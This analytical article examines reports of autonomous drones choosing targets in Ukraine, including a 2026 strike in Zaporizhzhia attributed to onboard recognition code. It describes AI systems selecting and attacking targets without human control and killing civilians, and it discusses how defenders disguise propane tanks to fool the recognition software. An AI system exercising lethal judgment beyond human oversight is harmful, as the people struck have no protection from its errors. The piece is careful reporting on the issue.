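The most explicit claim that software selected and killed people on its own concerns Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted drones later surveyed the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

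Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which, according to Small Wars Journal, prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Ukraine does not appear to have published such a rule. If his account is right, the drones were set to attack whatever they encountered, and nobody would have known until later whether one of the soldiers was wounded or trying to surrender.

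Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from the attacks. Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's anecdote, since he had little to gain by admitting to the tests while Ukraine was condemning Russia for similar ones.

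### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, without hitting the gas station or its propane tanks. The deaths resulted from a flying error, regardless of what the software had selected. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, although piloted drones also hit the wrong buildings.

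There is good evidence that the attack happened, since RBC-Ukraine reported two dead and nine injured the same day. The claim about autonomy came seven weeks later and is based on several findings, some stronger than others.

| Finding, according to Ukrainian officials and experts | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Strong support for the view that nobody was steering by radio | A drone on a preset route would look the same |
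| The drones carried Jetson Orin computers, which Nvidia recognised from photographs | Strong support for onboard processing of video | The computer may only have been navigating |
| The computer held images of the terrain | Strong support for navigation by camera | It has no bearing on who chose the target |
| The code listed types of object to recognise and attack | The best support for software choosing the target | Outsiders have to trust the Ukrainian experts' reading |
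| The gas station had propane tanks | Weak support for the tanks as the target | The drone never reached them |

*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, raises the point about preset routes and treats the code as decisive. Both armies steer some drones by fibre-optic cable, which would also explain the radio silence, though investigators would expect to find the spool.

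It is also unclear which wreckage supports which finding. Reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the *New York Times* article does not show the remains of the one that killed people. Ukrainian officials say they read an unencrypted computer from the drone that struck the city. If they did, publishing the code would let other specialists check the most important claim. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita adds that her statement depended on the findings being confirmed, a condition some other accounts omit.

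Even with the code, judging how far the software chose its own target would require knowing how far the drone could look for a match. If it could attack only within 50 metres of a point the operators had entered, the software was refining their aim at the gas station, but if it could attack any propane tank it saw on the way across the city, it was choosing targets in a much fuller sense. The published accounts do not give this distance.

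Human consent would not necessarily have protected anyone here, because an operator with the same orders might have approved the dive. By these accounts, Russian operators had deliberately sent the drone to a gas station, and local officials say the tests in the area also targeted fuel dispensers and propane tanks. But without an antenna on the drone, no operator had the chance to see the apartment building, or the people below it, and turn the drone away.

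### The price of waiting for approval

Sam Tangredi, a retired captain who teaches at the US Naval War College, argues that unmanned systems will have to make lethal decisions without direct human input in wartime. In Defense Daily's *Navy AI Expert*, he gives the example of the Triton, a naval surveillance drone that crews control from the United States. He contrasts this with a future war against an enemy of similar technical strength, which could presumably attack the long-distance communication links that such control requires. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

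The number of hits lost to an approval requirement is unknown. Neither side appears to have published a measured comparison of hit rates with and without onboard guidance. Developers argue that self-targeting drones can be more precise than human pilots, but they have a commercial interest in that claim. Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters hit perhaps three targets, and he gave no figure for ten piloted drones in the same place. The Bumblebee's total of 1,000 flights does not show how many hit their targets.

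An example with invented numbers illustrates what such a measurement would need to separate. Suppose an army sends 100 drones against lorries behind a jammer, and any drone that can complete its attack hits 80% of the time.

- If an operator must steer until impact, and the link lasts that long for 20 drones, the army gets 16 hits.
- If an operator picks the lorry and the software follows it, the link has to last only until the lorry is visible. If it does so for 60 drones, the army gets 48 hits.
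- If the software chooses, all 100 drones can search. Suppose that 50 find an enemy lorry, 10 pick something else and 40 find nothing. The army gets 40 correct hits and 8 wrong ones.

Leaving aside operators' own mistakes, drones that follow a target selected by a person do better in this example than drones that choose their own. If the jammer reaches farther and only 20 drones still have a link when the lorry comes into view, following yields 16 hits, while choosing still yields 40 hits and 8 mistakes. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting drones choose targets only when the link fails before anyone can see the target. Over short distances, operators can also control drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

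Speed poses a similar problem. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones in which people perform only the last step. If one operator takes 5 seconds to approve each interception, all 64 approvals take 320 seconds, during which an incoming drone flying at 50 metres a second travels 16 kilometres. Eight operators working in parallel would finish in 40 seconds, during which the drone would travel 2 kilometres. Approving interception of the whole incoming group at once would be faster still, and the risk to civilians in the air would be small if radar had tracked every member of the group.

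The reply to both arguments is that a broader permission also allows a wider range of errors. The eight wrong hits in the example might be eight burnt-out wrecks or eight ambulances, and a commander who approved only an area and a class would not know which. Semafor reported that a senior American special operations officer urged troops to make sure that AI uses violence only where they intend it.

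Software errors also repeat. If one pilot mistakes a bus for a lorry, the next may notice, but if the software has the same flaw, every copy will tend to make the mistake whenever a similar bus appears. Drones without antennas cannot receive a correction in flight. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia are trying to exploit this uniformity by propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the software does not recognise them. This may save a tank, but a drone that fails to find one might fly on to something else in the city that resembles its training pictures.

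The Red Cross proposed in Geneva that targets be limited to objects that are military by nature, which would reduce such errors. The limit would exclude propane tanks, which look the same on camera whether they are behind a barracks or a shop.
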